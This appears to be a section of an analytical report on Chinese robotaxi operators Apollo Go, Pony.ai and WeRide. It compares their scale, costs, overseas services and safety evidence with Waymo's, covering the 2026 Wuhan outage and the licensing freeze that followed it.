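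In August, Baidu (2026) reported that Apollo Go had driven over 350 million autonomous kilometres, more than 240 million of them fully driverless. The driverless portion is about 150 million miles, more than half of Waymo's total in June. In the earlier ranked-frequency model with a = 2, this gap would make Apollo Go's failure rate only about a third higher than Waymo's if everything else were equal. Much else is different, but Apollo Go has driven enough driverless miles to have met rare situations.

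Pony.ai, a smaller follower, survived with the help of revenue from other businesses. It launched its PonyPilot service in Guangzhou in 2018 and added a truck business two years later. California suspended its driverless testing permit in 2021 after one of its cars hit a road divider. According to *小马智行* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Peng told staff in 2022, as investors were retreating, that the company's main goal was survival. Robotaxis brought in only 13.1% of revenue that year and 9.7% in 2024. Much of the rest came from trucks. The company also tried selling driver assistance to carmakers, but gave up in 2024, partly because the planned car models did not reach mass production.

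Pony.ai had almost 300 robotaxis in mid-2025. Its press release *Pony.ai Expands Robotaxi Commercialization With ATBB* put the fleet at more than 1,159 around the turn of the year. By September 30, 2026, it had 2,768, according to its third-quarter results (小马智行, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). The same filing gives a target of 3,500 by the end of the year and describes a connected service area of more than 1,000 square kilometres in Guangzhou.

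Pony.ai has also done this on a modest budget. 虎嗅网 reports that the company's operating expenses for the quarter were $76.6 million, or about $300 million a year at that pace, while General Motors spent more than $1 billion a year on Cruise. Wages and cars cost less in China, so the comparison overstates how efficient Pony.ai is. Still, it suggests that a company can run thousands of driverless cars without Waymo's or Tesla's money.

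Two of the companies that followed, Pony.ai and WeRide, were still losing money in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026), although WeRide's revenue rose 88% from a year earlier. 虎嗅网 reports that Pony.ai's cars now earn more than they cost to operate in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but not enough to pay for research and expanding to new cities.

Service abroad is useful evidence because foreign regulators have no duty to help a Chinese company succeed. China Services Info reported that WeRide began fully driverless paid rides in Abu Dhabi in late November 2025. Almost 46% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from outside China. Pony.ai started a service in Zagreb on April 8, 2026, and by September it was carrying invited passengers there with no human driver, which is quick for a new country. But the trial is small, and by the end of October the Zagreb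 cars had driven a little over 200,000 kilometres in total, too short a distance to show whether they were safer than human drivers.

Like the leader, Pony.ai now argues that its technology will be hard for others to copy. It says in its filing that training by reinforcement learning in simulation, combined with what it learns from its fleet, gives it a "moat". But Pony.ai itself caught up by building its own system, and it has an obvious interest in saying that other companies can't do the same.

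### What their safety claims rest on

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in November that robotaxis' safety record is about ten times as good as human drivers', according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026). That would put them in the same range as Waymo. But the report doesn't give a crash count, a definition of a crash or a human crash rate, so readers can't repeat the calculation. In its results, Baidu describes Apollo Go's safety record only as "outstanding".

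Pony.ai offers slightly better evidence. When it renewed the insurance for its newest robotaxis, the premium per car fell by 19%, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so the discount is a real sign that claims have been low. But it doesn't give a failure rate, because premiums also reflect repair costs, hours on the road, policy limits and how much the insurer wants a large customer.

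The public has learned of individual failures mainly when passengers or bystanders reported them. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car in Chongqing drove a passenger past barriers and warning signs into a construction pit. The Next Web (2026) says local residents got her out unharmed with a ladder. Outsiders can use Waymo's recall filings to count how often its cars entered work zones, but they can't tell whether the Apollo Go incident was an isolated case.

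### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Apollo Go's cars began stopping in the middle of roads across Wuhan, where it runs its largest driverless service. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car said a network problem was the cause. The 20-minute trip took almost two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

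Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central systems and that the driving software itself had probably not failed. He also said that cars that lose contact should pull over, not stop in a traffic lane. If he is right about the cause, Apollo Go's cars relied on the connection for more than occasional advice. Wuhan would then be stronger evidence than the San Francisco power cut that the organisation and its equipment are hard to get right, because in San Francisco Waymo's cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the long stops.

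Apollo Go suspended service throughout Wuhan the next day. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported on August 3 that customers could call cars again in three districts. FintecDaily described the districts as outlying areas with easier roads, and found that users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car.

The authorities also stopped granting permission nationwide to add cars, begin tests or enter new cities, even to companies that had nothing to do with the outage (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Regulators finished a safety review of the whole industry in late June and then gradually resumed licensing, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star (2026, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*). During the freeze, Pony.ai and WeRide kept growing on permissions they already had. Caixin Global (2026) reported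 in late May that they had added hundreds of cars that year.

Apollo Go seems to have slowed sharply. It had given more than 20 million rides by February, and Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts the total at more than 23 million by mid-August. That is roughly 3 million rides in six months, compared with 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025. Both totals are rounded, so the true figure could be nearer 2 or 4 million, but even 4 million would be a large drop. The robotaxi section of Baidu's second-quarter results gave no ride count for the quarter. The third-quarter distance that 杨 reported averages about 1.6 million autonomous miles a week.

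### Why the comparison with Waymo stays open

The length of a suspension depends on the regulator as well as the fault. Waymo resumed rides in San Francisco the day after the power cut, while Apollo Go was off Wuhan's roads for four months. The Wuhan failure looks worse, but Apollo Go might have returned sooner under California's rules.

"Driverless" doesn't always mean the same thing in Chinese permits either. In 2025 Shanghai licensed companies to sell "driverless" rides in certain zones, but the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai rolls out commercial robotaxi service* (2025) notes that some of the cars still carried safety staff in the passenger seat. Those cars' crash records would have the same weakness as those of Tesla's robotaxis with monitors on board. Baidu's running total separates fully driverless kilometres from the rest, but its third-quarter figure doesn't.

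The larger obstacle is that China has no public equivalent of NHTSA's crash reports. By late July neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained what stopped the cars in Wuhan, and FintecDaily was still waiting for an explanation in September. Unlike with Waymo's power-cut failure, other followers therefore can't test their own systems for the same fault.

The three companies have shown that followers can copy a working driverless service and run it on a large scale at a lower cost. Outsiders don't know whether they have copied Waymo's reliability, because they can't calculate an injury crash rate for any of the three. American limits on Chinese software in connected cars make direct competition in Waymo's home cities unlikely. It is more likely in London, where Apollo Go is testing and plans to admit the public in 2027, Pony.ai is preparing to deploy its cars, and Waymo also intends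 to launch. If British regulators publish crashes and mileage for each company, outsiders will be able to compare Waymo with its Chinese followers on the same streets.
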